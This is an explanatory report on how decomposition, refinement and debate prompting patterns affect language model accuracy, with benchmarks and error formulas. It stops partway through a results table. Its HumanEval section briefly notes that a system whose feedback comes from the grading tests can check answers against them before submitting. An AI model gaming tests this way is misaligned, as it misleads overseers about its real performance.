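# Decomposition, refinement and debate as reasoning patterns in language models, and how their value depends on the task

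## What the three patterns are and how they are tested

A large language model is a program that continues text. It often does better on problems that take several steps when it uses a reasoning pattern, a repeatable sequence of step types that a prompt or its training leads it to follow. The three patterns covered here are decomposition (splitting the problem into parts), refinement (writing a draft and revising it) and debate (drawing up rival plans and picking one). Methods built on them have multiplied since 2022. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) catalogued 58 text-based prompting techniques, including families for decomposition and self-criticism. Results are mixed, partly because the same word often covers different procedures.

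### Why written steps help

A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It takes in everything written so far, computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning in these models as this loop repeated. The choice of token usually involves some chance, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. At zero the model always takes the most likely token, and at higher values repeated runs give different texts.

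A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. If it must answer immediately, it has to do all the arithmetic in one go, but if it first writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result in the next step. Reasoning written out before the final answer is called a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to produce it by putting a few worked solutions in the prompt. In one of their questions, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples in the prompt gave only final answers, but when they showed the working, it wrote 23 - 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

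Two control tests help explain why this works. When Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots instead of reasoning, it scored about the same as with no reasoning, so extra tokens alone do not explain the gain. Scores were also about the same as with no reasoning when the reasoning came after the answer. The gain seems to come from the content of the steps, when they are written early enough for the answer to depend on them. The steps are still not necessarily a faithful record of the model's internal computation, and Anand and colleagues stress that a chain can contain errors or justify an answer after the fact.

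The same researchers read 50 wrong solutions from one model. In 46% of them, the reasoning was almost right, with only a calculation error or one missing step. The other 54% had serious errors of understanding or coherence. Reviewing a solution might fix a minor error, but a misread problem probably needs a different approach from the start. This is one reason to expect that no single pattern suits every failure.

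Since sampling involves chance, one chain may go wrong where another goes right. Self-consistency exploits this. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, set it out in three steps: prompt for a chain of thought, sample many chains instead of one, then discard the reasoning and take the most common final answer. For sampled answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$ the method returns

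$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM-540B went from 56.5% to 74.4% on grade-school word problems. The method needs answers that a program can count, such as a number or a letter, and does not carry over directly to essays.

Voting can succeed even when most single answers are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time. If the other 70% of its answers are spread over many different wrong answers, the right one still wins. Accuracy does not always rise with the number of samples, although the guide states that it rises steadily. If 40% of the samples land on the same wrong answer, more sampling makes that answer more likely to win. Yes/no questions have only one wrong answer, so voting helps only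 where the model is right more than half the time.

A reasoning model is trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before it answers. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high score. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2025) gives OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek R1 as examples of reasoning models. Such a model may split, check and compare without being prompted, so results from older models may not apply to it.

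### One problem, three patterns

Hao, Li and colleagues (2025) published short prompts for all three patterns in *RL of Thoughts*. Their system chooses among these prompts while it solves a problem. One simple sample problem is to count the flowers in Mark's garden, which has ten yellow flowers, 80% more purple flowers than yellow, and a quarter as many green flowers as yellow and purple together. The answer is 35.

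For decomposition, the first prompt reads "Please decompose the current task into subtasks" and includes an instruction not to calculate anything yet. For a problem about counting flowers, a model might list three subtasks, which are to count the purple flowers, count the green ones, and add everything up. The model then receives a second prompt once for each subtask, along with the earlier results, and calculates 10 × 1.8 = 18, then (10 + 18) × 0.25 = 7, then 10 + 18 + 7 = 35. In a final call, the model writes a summary, and only that summary is passed on. With three subtasks, the process takes five calls to the model.

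Refinement starts from an existing draft. Hao and colleagues supply one containing the error 10 × (1 + 0.8) = 17, with the prompt "Please check and refine the current thought here". A model that catches the error changes 17 to 18. If it misses the error, the later steps give 33.75 flowers, an absurd total that another check might catch. A model can also change a correct 18 to a wrong answer. Each refinement takes one model call.

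In single-model debate, the first prompt asks for "three different alternative plans", again without calculation. The model might propose counting each colour in turn, expressing each colour as a multiple of the number of yellow flowers, or setting up an equation for the total. A second prompt asks which plan is most promising. Suppose the model picks the second plan. A third prompt asks for exactly one step of that plan, and the model writes that yellow and purple together make 10 × 2.8 = 28. The pattern ends after these three calls, before the model has counted the green flowers.

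A plain chain of thought would probably solve this problem too. Each pattern can fail in a different place. Decomposition depends on a sensible split, refinement on recognising an error, and debate on ranking plans before their outcomes are known. In all three, the model writes the text, while ordinary code builds each prompt, processes the reply and decides when to loop. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this code the harness in *Agentic Large Language Models*. A whole pattern can also fit in a single long prompt, but the model may not keep the steps separate.

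### Several meanings for each word

Of the three terms, "debate" covers the widest range of methods. In the garden example, one model compares its own plans before carrying any of them out, whereas multi-agent debate starts from finished answers. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) give the same question to several copies of a model, show each copy the others' replies, ask for an updated response and repeat. In their illustration, two copies calculate the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy first answers 225 and the other 595. After reading the exchange, the first changes its answer to 560, and a round later both give 595, which is correct. The procedure doesn't require any copy to defend a position, and Du and colleagues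 found the copies rather quick to agree.

A more adversarial form of debate assigns a position to each side. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023), one model instance takes the affirmative side, a second is told to disagree, and a third acts as judge. The judge ends the debate when it finds a solution, or extracts one when the rounds run out. In the paper's example, a circle rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The affirmative side says it makes three revolutions, the negative side points out that the trip around the large circle adds one more, and the judge settles on the correct answer of four. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instead test debate as a way to help a weaker judge supervise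 stronger models.

Refinement methods differ mainly in where the feedback comes from. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "intrinsic self-correction" for a model that reviews its work using only its own abilities, which this report also calls "intrinsic refinement". *Self-Refine* (2023), in which one model drafts, comments and revises in a loop, is an example. Other systems use outside feedback, such as a search result, a program's error message or a second model's judgment. Some experiments use the answer key to decide when to stop revising. Their results are easy to misread because the key keeps the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, and people who need a model to solve a problem don't have the key.

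A model can plan a decomposition in advance, as in Least-to-Most prompting, where it lists the subproblems and then solves them in order. It can also decompose the problem as it works. In Self-Ask, the model decides whether it needs a follow-up question, and in Recursion-of-Thought, it hands off a hard piece when it meets one. Advance plans are easier to inspect, but they commit the model to a split before it has learned anything from solving the parts. Decomposition is not clearly separate from chain of thought, which, as Schulhoff and colleagues note, often breaks a problem down too. Here, decomposition means that the split is an explicit step.

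### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from a few public question sets whose answers a program can check. The most common is GSM8K. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, with 1,319 in the test set. Each problem takes several steps of simple arithmetic, and the difficulty lies in keeping track of the quantities. MATH is harder because a solver has to find a method as well as carry it out. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) presents its 12,500 problems, which come from high-school competitions in seven subjects and are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty.

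*Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) lists AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, among the contests that supplied MATH's problems. Researchers also use recent AIME exams as a separate test. One year's exams contain only 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, and two methods that score 13.3% and 16.7% differ by one problem.

GPQA consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing yields 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that it has 448 questions and that experts in the field scored 65%, while skilled non-experts with web access and more than half an hour per question scored 34%. Many papers use only the Diamond subset, 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong. Answering GPQA questions takes knowledge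 as well as inference, and rearranging the reasoning steps cannot supply a fact that the model lacks.

StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that don't state the reasoning steps needed to answer them. In the standard example, which gave *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021) its title, a solver must recognize the need to compare when Aristotle lived with when the laptop appeared. *Rethinking with Retrieval* (2023) reports an average of 2.93 reasoning steps per question. Such questions seem well suited to decomposition, but random guessing scores about 50%, and a lucky guess gets the same credit as a sound argument. ARC-Challenge, which is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, consists of multiple-choice school science questions that simple retrieval and word-association programs got wrong.

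HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, scored by running tests on the programs a system writes. The system can easily get outside feedback by running its draft and reading any error. A refinement method may therefore do better on code than on mathematics mainly because it had this feedback for code and none for mathematics. If the feedback comes from the same tests that determine the score, the system can check its answers against the grading before submitting them.

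### Headroom and matched compute

Headroom is the share of questions a model still gets wrong, and it limits how much any pattern can improve accuracy. In Hao and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct correctly answers 93.93% of GSM8K questions and 36.60% of GPQA questions when asked directly, which leaves at most 6.07 points to gain on GSM8K and 63.40 on GPQA. If a pattern adds ten points on GPQA and one on GSM8K, that difference alone doesn't show that the pattern works especially well for science.

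Dividing a gain by the headroom, the distance from the baseline score to 100%, makes gains on different tests somewhat easier to compare. In Wang and colleagues' tests with PaLM-540B, self-consistency added 17.9 points on GSM8K and 3.5 on ARC-Challenge, a fivefold difference. These gains are 41% and 24% of the headroom, which is less than a twofold difference. But some headroom is harder to reach, since the last few errors on an easy test may be the hardest to fix.

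Matched compute means that each method being compared is allowed the same number of samples or tokens. This can change which method looks better, as in Huang and colleagues' test on GSM8K. Multi-agent debate with nine responses per question scored 83.0%, slightly above self-consistency with three responses (82.5%) but well below self-consistency with nine (88.2%).

The number of responses is only a rough measure of compute. In a debate, each later response also requires the model to process the other copies' answers, so nine debate responses use more compute than nine independent ones. Hao and colleagues' blocks also differ, since a split into three subtasks takes five calls and a refinement takes one. A fair comparison would report tokens, including input tokens. Methods matched on compute can still differ in other ways, and Anand and colleagues warn that a reported gain may come from the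 prompt, retrieved documents, the design of a checker or the structure of one benchmark.

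## How decomposition works and where it breaks

Decomposition replaces one hard problem with several easier ones, but the model must also split the problem and combine the results. Decomposition helps only if the model does both reliably and the parts are clearly easier for it than the whole.

### The procedure

*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. The task is to replace each name in the list Lucy, Abdou, Olivier with its length plus one, reverse the list, and return the first two items. The model first proposes subproblems. P-1 is to replace each name with its length plus one, and P-2 is to reverse the result. P-2 contains a placeholder for the answer to P-1, so the code around the model can determine that P-1 must be solved first.

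The code sends P-1 back to the model, which splits it again. Three of the new questions are each about the length of a single name. They don't depend on each other, so they could run at the same time. A fourth adds one to each length, so it has to run after them. The lengths are 4, 5 and 7, so the answer to P-1 is the list 5, 6, 8. The code pastes this list into P-2, and the model reverses it to 8, 6, 5. In a last call, the model receives the original problem and the solved subproblems and returns 8, 6.

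Mistakes can enter at every stage. The model may propose the wrong parts, leave out a dependency, get a part wrong, or combine correct parts wrongly. The handover can also fail if the model writes a placeholder in a format that the code doesn't recognise.

### Who makes the split and what each part sees

Decomposition methods differ mainly in who decides how to split the problem and in how much the model sees while it works on one part. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a few examples of problems split into subproblems in the prompt. The model imitates these examples when it lists its own subproblems, and it solves the original question last.

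*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) takes more preparation because each kind of subtask needs its own handler, which can be a prompt, ordinary code or a search engine. The model picks one subquestion at a time, after seeing the earlier answers, and names the handler for it. If one handler performs badly, a person can repair or replace it without changing the others.

Plan-and-Solve needs neither examples nor extra code. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) told the model to devise a plan and then carry it out in the same reply. They checked 100 replies and found a plan in 90. In the recursive method of Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues, the model also decides whether to split the problem, and it can answer "This is a unit problem" instead.

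| Method | Who makes the split | When | What the model sees while solving a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-to-Most | The model, imitating examples for that task | Before solving anything | The current subproblem and all earlier ones with their answers |
| Decomposed Prompting | The model, using subtask types that a person designed | One subquestion at a time | The current query and examples of that subtask |
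| Plan-and-Solve | The model, without examples | At the start of a single reply | The whole problem, the plan and all work so far |
| Recursive decomposition | The model, with examples that may come from other tasks | Repeatedly, until a part looks simple enough | The current part and the answers it depends on |

Showing the model only one subproblem at a time keeps irrelevant text out of the prompt and leaves room for more examples. Khot and colleagues tested this on a task in which the model joins the letters at a given position in several words. They compared separate handlers with a single chain-of-thought prompt that spelled out the same procedure. The separate handlers did better and stayed close to 100% accuracy as the number of words grew, while the single prompt lost accuracy. Separation itself seems to have helped, at least with a GPT-3 model from 2022. However, each subproblem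 has to contain everything the model needs to solve it.

Some gains that researchers credit to decomposition have little to do with splitting the reasoning. Khot and colleagues raised a GSM8K score from 36% to 50.6% without changing the model's reasoning, by adding a second call that extracted the final answer from the chain of thought. The original program had looked for the words "answer is" and missed answers phrased in other ways.

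### How errors build up

If a task has $n$ steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability $p$, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$.

Voting at each step changes this a great deal. With three independent attempts per step, the majority is right if at least two attempts are right:

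$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.970299 + 0.029403 \approx 0.9997.$$

The whole task now succeeds with probability $0.9997^{100} \approx 0.97$, using 300 calls instead of 100. Voting at every step matters because generating three complete solutions would also take 300 calls, but each solution is right only 37% of the time, and at least two of the three are right only about 30% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the attempts fail independently. If a mistake in one attempt is always repeated in the others, three attempts are no better than one, and the success rate for the whole task falls back to 37%. If the model usually makes the same mistake at a particular step, voting makes that step less reliable. The whole task can't succeed more often than its worst step, so one such step can be enough to make it fail more often than not.

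The method also depends on a correct split. Voting on the steps in a plan can't restore a step that the plan leaves out. If the split is right 80% of the time, the 97% above drops to about 78%. Finally, like self-consistency, the method needs answers that code can match. With free text, a second model would have to judge which answers mean the same thing, and it would make its own errors.

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues use similar arithmetic to work out when splitting can beat a direct attempt. Let $d$ be the probability that the split is right, $m$ the probability that the model combines the results correctly, and $q_1, \dots, q_w$ the probabilities of solving the $w$ parts. The whole succeeds with probability

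$$d \cdot m \cdot q_1 q_2 \cdots q_w.$$

Because no factor can exceed 1, splitting beats a direct success rate of $u$ only if $dm > u$ and every part has a success rate above $u$. Meeting these conditions is not sufficient. If the model solves a problem directly 80% of the time, and splitting and combining each succeed 90% of the time, then $dm = 0.81$. The parts would all have to be solved correctly in about 99% of attempts to break even.

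The formula doesn't account for recovery from errors. In the recursive method, the final prompt allows the model to fix mistakes in the subresults, so a wrong part doesn't always ruin the answer. Still, the experiments fit the prediction that splitting hurts on easy problems and helps on hard ones. They used Llama 3 70B on 100 problems at each difficulty level, with extra samples for the other methods to match compute. On joining letters from a list of words, recursive decomposition began to outperform the other methods somewhere between 20 and 50 words when the prompt had examples of the same task, and between 10 and 20 words when the examples came from other tasks. On replacing words with their lengths and reversing the list, it began to do so between 5 and 7 words. Below those points, the plainer methods did as well or better.

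### The last-letter task

The best-known early evidence for decomposition comes from a toy problem in which the model joins the last letter of each word in a list, so "think, machine, learning" becomes "keg". With Least-to-Most prompting, the model first solves "think, machine" to get "ke", then adds the "g" from "learning". With chain of thought, it writes down every last letter and joins them all at the end.

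Zhou and colleagues tested both on 500 lists at each length, using OpenAI's code-davinci-002. The prompts showed only lists of two and three words. As the test lists grew from 4 to 12 words, accuracy fell from 94.0% to 74.0% with Least-to-Most and from 84.2% to 31.8% with chain of thought. Without any written steps, the model scored zero at every length. Raising the number of examples to eight brought chain of thought to only 38.4% on lists of 12.

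These numbers allow a rough check of the $p^n$ rule. Least-to-Most takes three joining steps on a list of 4 words, so 94% overall accuracy means about 98% per step. Eleven steps at that rate would give 80% on lists of 12, fairly close to the actual 74%. The same calculation for chain of thought predicts 53%, far above the actual 32%. It seems that each step stayed about equally difficult in Least-to-Most, while chain of thought had to join many letters at once, which got harder as the list grew. Of 20 failures examined at length 12, 19 involved a dropped or added letter, and only one involved a wrong last letter.

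The comparison did not match compute, since Least-to-Most used about a dozen calls for a list of 12 words and chain of thought used one. The task also suits the method unusually well because it is obvious how to split a list. On GSM8K the overall gain was small, from 60.9% to 62.4%. Least-to-Most scored slightly lower than chain of thought on problems with two steps (74.5% against 76.7%) and higher on those with at least five (45.2% against 39.1%).

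### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied step-by-step voting to a much longer task, the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of $D$ disks needs at least $2^D - 1$ moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, models that had to write out the whole solution did well up to five or six disks and then failed almost completely.

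The researchers asked for one move per call. The prompt contained the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model not trained for long reasoning. The system discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. It sampled answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of every other, and all of the million moves it chose this way were correct.

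A lead of three votes is a stricter rule than a majority of three. If a right answer with probability $p$ competes against a single wrong one, the right answer gets ahead by $k$ votes first with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

The model's error rate was on the order of one in a thousand. At exactly that rate, taking the majority of three votes at each step would solve the whole puzzle without an error only about 4% of the time. Continuing to vote until one answer leads by three would do so about 99.9% of the time, and it needs hardly any more votes, because the first three agree at most steps.

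Even so, three votes per move require more than 3.1 million calls. The cost depends heavily on the model, and Meyerson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. It also depends on how finely the task is divided. If each call has to produce $m$ moves and votes count only when whole sequences match, the cost under their formula rises by a factor of about $1/p^{m-1}$. With a per-step accuracy $p$ of 99%, that factor is 2.7 for 100 moves per call and roughly 23,000 for 1,000.

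The evidence that errors were independent is weaker than the perfect result suggests. In a trial on 10,000 random steps, the researchers ran the model twice and found no step that it got wrong both times. But at one error per thousand steps, chance alone would produce only about 0.01 such steps, so the trial rules out only strong correlation. The full run did show some correlation. When the researchers kept the long and badly formatted replies, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than chance would produce, and one step took 18 rounds to settle. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, which is why discarding them helped.

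The experiment shows that a small model can execute a very long plan. It doesn't test whether a model can find one, since the prompt supplied the strategy and the researchers chose how to split the task. A short computer program also solves the puzzle perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues make the same distinction between insight and execution, and they leave open which important problems can be divided into steps this small.

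### Matching the method to the task

On more ordinary tasks, the best way to decompose seems to vary. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. One of them, ReAct, chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. Another, Plan-and-Execute, lists the subtasks first and then handles each in a separate model call. One version of it also records which subtasks depend on which, so that independent ones can run in parallel. The tests included mathematics, code, writing a story that includes the answers to five trivia questions, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document.

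| Method | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval (code) | Trivia story | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 32.8 | 17.1 | 83.6 | 46.5 | 60.3 |
| Chain of thought | 93.5 | 50.1 | 86.2 | 49.6 | 63.2 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 92.1 | 49.4 | 84.5 | 48.8 | 62.1 |
| ReAct | 91.6 | 44.7 | 89.9 | 61.5 | 53.3 |
| Plan-and-Execute | 92.5 | 52.1 | 82.5 | 62.5 | 63.0 |
| Plan-and-Execute with dependencies | 90.8 | 48.0 | 84.3 | 64.3 | 65.2 |

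The clearest gain is on the trivia story, where methods that use several calls beat chain of thought by 12 to 15 points, which makes sense because each trivia question is a separate small job. On GSM8K, no form of decomposition beat chain of thought. On MATH, Plan-and-Execute gained two points but used nearly eleven times as many tokens as the single-call method that used the most. The comparison has no self-consistency baseline, so it can't show whether using those tokens for extra samples and a vote would have done better. The study's error bars are small, but they reflect five repeated runs at temperature zero and don't measure how much the scores would change with different questions.

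Liu and colleagues conclude that chain of thought suits mathematics, ReAct suits code, and the dependency version suits writing. But in their second test, on MT-bench, a set of open-ended questions that another model graded, chain of thought scored higher than ReAct on coding, 6.76 to 6.35. They suggest that ReAct did worse because it couldn't run the code.

Under their selection rule, a model first reads the question and picks one of the six methods. Once the method produces a solution, a model rates its confidence in that solution from 0 to 1. The system accepts the solution if the rating is at least 0.7. Otherwise it switches methods, up to three times. It moves from a direct answer to single-call methods and then to multi-call ones, choosing at random within each group. About 85% of the final answers came from single-call methods.

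The full system scored 88.55% on HumanEval with an average of 846 tokens. When the researchers replaced its first choice of method with a random one, accuracy fell only to 87.19%, but token use more than tripled to 2,782. Without the confidence check, accuracy fell to 85.98%. On this test, then, the choice of method mostly reduced token use, and the check did more for accuracy. ReAct on its own scored higher than the full system but used more tokens. The researchers also picked the 0.7 threshold using the trivia story task, which is one of the benchmarks in the main results.

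### Where decomposition breaks

Models struggle to recover from a bad split. Zhou and colleagues found that when they split problems by hand, the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had previously failed. This suggests splitting was the hard part, though a good handmade split also contains much of the reasoning. Examples of good splits don't transfer well to other kinds of problems. A model shown how to break up a mathematics problem didn't learn from it how to break up "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

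Liu and colleagues conclude instead that the model that solves the parts matters more than the one that plans. They paired Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on MATH. With a 14-billion-parameter planner, enlarging the solver from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters raised accuracy from 17.9% to 53.2%. With a 14-billion-parameter solver, enlarging the planner in the same way raised it from 38.7% to 53.2%. But most of the gain from the larger solver came from replacing a very weak one. Between 7 and 14 billion parameters, enlarging either model helped about equally, by 10 points for the planner and 9 for the solver.

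Some plans fail because they aren't in a format that code can use, and better reasoning doesn't guarantee a usable format. In the same study, neither of two small models specialised in mathematics produced a plan in the required format for any of 605 problems. At 14 billion parameters, the ordinary model broke the format 20 times, and a version trained on the output of a reasoning model broke it 172 times.

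Planning also does little for a model that has misread the question. Wang, Xu and colleagues sorted the errors on 100 GSM8K problems. With a plain chain of thought, 12 problems had a missing step and 27 had a misunderstanding. Their most detailed planning prompt cut missing steps to 7 but left misunderstandings at 27. On the whole test set, the basic planning prompt raised accuracy from 56.4% to 58.2%, about 24 more correct answers out of 1,319. Sampling ten plain chains of thought and voting on the answer reached 70.7%.

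When the model sees only one part of a problem, it can lose context it needs. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues describe cases in which the model got the placeholder format wrong, so the next call received "Reverse the following list:" with no list after it. The final call could sometimes still get the right answer because it included the original problem, but it did so by ignoring the parts and solving the whole problem directly. This abandons decomposition and works only if the problem is easy enough.

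Decomposition can also fail when subproblems interact. Suppose a model plans a trip with a budget of $1,000 and hands the flights and the hotel to separate calls. Each call may find something for $700, which is within the budget, but together they cost $1,400. Solving the subproblems in order helps only if the second call is told what the first one spent, and even then the first may leave too little for the second. A model can also solve each part correctly but combine them wrongly. Zhou and colleagues had a model translate commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. With least-to-most prompting, the model got 99.7% right, but in 7 of its 13 failures it read "after" as "and", which put correct actions in the wrong order.

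Finally, the conditions above suggest that splitting won't help with a question about a single fact, because no part of the question is easier than the whole. There is little direct evidence on this. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that planning raised the score on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, from 65.2% to 71.9%. But they compared planning with chain of thought, so the result doesn't show that planning beats answering directly.

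Splitting a question can help when the system can look things up. In one example from Khot and colleagues, the system has to find the country where the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured. A first search finds the manufacturer, Mack Rides, and a second finds that the company is German. With OpenAI's Codex model, searching for each subquestion beat a single search on two of three question sets and scored about the same on the third, HotpotQA.

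## How refinement works and where it breaks

Refinement revises an answer to the whole problem instead of splitting the problem into parts. Its value depends on how often a review corrects a wrong answer and how often it makes a right answer wrong.

### Draft, critique and revision

In *Self-Refine*, a single model writes a draft, gives feedback on it and revises it, with a separate prompt for each step. The feedback prompt includes examples that steer the model towards naming a particular fault and proposing a fix. The revision prompt includes all earlier drafts and feedback so that the model is less likely to repeat a mistake. The model repeats the feedback and revision steps until it suggests no more changes, or for at most four rounds.

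In one example, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to $N$ in a loop. The model comments that the loop is slow and that the formula $N(N+1)/2$ gives the same total. The revised program uses the formula.

The experiments covered seven tasks with OpenAI models of the time. Gains were large on tasks with many acceptable answers. When GPT-4 wrote replies in a conversation, the refined reply won 74.6% of preference comparisons. On GSM8K, refinement added at most 0.2 points. ChatGPT got about a quarter of the GSM8K problems wrong, yet its feedback on 94% of all the problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain rose above five points.

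Feedback matters more on some tasks than on others. When the task was to reverse a review's sentiment, specific feedback gave a score of 43.2, generic feedback 31.2 and no feedback 0. When the task was to speed up programs, the corresponding scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. Among 35 failed refinements in code and mathematics, the feedback proposed an unsuitable fix in 61% and put the error in the wrong place in 33%. In the other 6%, the feedback was good but the model applied it incorrectly.

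### When revision pays

Let $a$ be the model's accuracy before revision, $c$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $r$ the share of right answers that it damages. After one round, the right answers are those that were right and stayed right, plus those that were wrong and got repaired:

$$a' = a(1-r) + (1-a)c.$$

Accuracy rises only if the repairs outnumber the damage, so $(1-a)c$ must exceed $ar$. Rearranged, this means that revision helps only while

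$$a < \frac{c}{c+r}.$$

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) measures the same two abilities, with $1-r$ as the "confidence level" and $c$ as the "critique score".

Suppose revision corrects 30% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. Revision then raises accuracy only if the model starts below 75%. A model that starts at 60% rises to 66%, but one that starts at 90% falls to 84%. The same correction and error rates can help a weak model and hurt a strong one because the strong model has more right answers to spoil.

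If both rates stay the same in every round, accuracy approaches $c/(c+r)$, and each round multiplies the remaining gap by $1-c-r$. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives this result. In the example, accuracy rises from 60% to 66%, 69.6% and 71.8%, approaching 75%. If accuracy starts above the limit, it falls towards it. Real rates probably change between rounds, since errors missed in one review are likely to be harder to find.

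### Answer keys and weak first prompts

Several early papers reported that models could correct their own reasoning. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to experimental design. Some studies used the answer key to stop revision once an answer was correct, so correct answers were never revised and $r$ was zero.

When the answer key was used to reject wrong answers, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7% in at most two rounds of revision. But most of that gain needs no reasoning, because each question has only five options, and a program that replaced each rejected answer with a random untried option would fix half the errors in two tries and reach 87.9%.

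Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 fell to 38.1% after one round. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often seem relevant to the question, so asking the model to look for problems pushes it towards one of them. The losses on GSM8K were smaller. Over two rounds, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 74.7% and GPT-4 from 95.5% to 89.0%, a loss of 13 questions out of 200 for GPT-4.

The prompt's wording affected how far scores fell. One round of refinement lowered Llama 2's score from 62.0% to 43.5% with a prompt to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% with a prompt to verify the answer and explain. None of the three wordings tested improved scores on either of two benchmarks.

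Huang and colleagues also object to the first prompt in one *Self-Refine* task, which asks for text that includes 20 to 30 given words. The prompt didn't clearly say that all of them had to appear. The feedback step then pointed out the missing words, and coverage rose from 44.0% to 67.0%. With the word "all" added to the first prompt, a single call covered 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%. The earlier gain came mostly from stating the task properly. The objection doesn't obviously extend to the other *Self-Refine* tasks, such as making a program faster.

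These results describe models from 2023. The two design problems can affect a test of any model.

### Puzzles that are easy to check

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, argue that whether it helps depends on the task. They tested intrinsic refinement with five newer models at temperature zero. The tasks included satisfiability puzzles, BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH, 23 kinds of difficult reasoning task), multiple-choice questions from the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam, and three word games.

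A satisfiability puzzle lists conditions such as "$x_1$ is true or $x_2$ is false". The solver has to set every variable to true or false so that all the conditions hold. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires testing each condition once.

On 234 of these puzzles, Mistral Large started at 34.6%. Revision repaired 32.5% of all puzzles and damaged 2.1%, which brought it to 65.0%. To get the rates in the formula, the repairs have to be divided by the wrong answers and the damage by the right ones:

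$$c = \frac{32.5}{65.4} \approx 0.50, \qquad r = \frac{2.1}{34.6} \approx 0.06, \qquad \frac{c}{c+r} \approx 0.89.$$

Claude Haiku 4.5 started at almost the same level, 35.0%, on 400 multiple-choice BBEH questions. Revision corrected wrong answers on 12.75% of all questions and spoiled right answers on 13.25%, for a final score of 34.5%. Here $c$ is about 0.20, $r$ is about 0.38, and the break-even point is 34%, just below the model's starting score. Model quality alone doesn't explain the difference, since the same model spoiled none of its right answers on the satisfiability puzzles.

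However, refinement doesn't always improve results, even on puzzles whose answers are easy to check. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, ran one round of Self-Refine on the Game of 24, in which the solver combines four given numbers into an expression that equals 24. One calculation is enough to check an answer. GPT-4o almost doubled its score, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 84.7% to 52.0%. The table below converts results from Stav and colleagues and Wan and colleagues into the same rates.

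| Model and task | Accuracy before (%) | Repair rate $c$ (%) | Damage rate $r$ (%) | Break-even point (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, satisfiability | 34.6 | 50 | 6 | 89 | 65.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, satisfiability | 75.6 | 74 | 0 | 100 | 93.6 |
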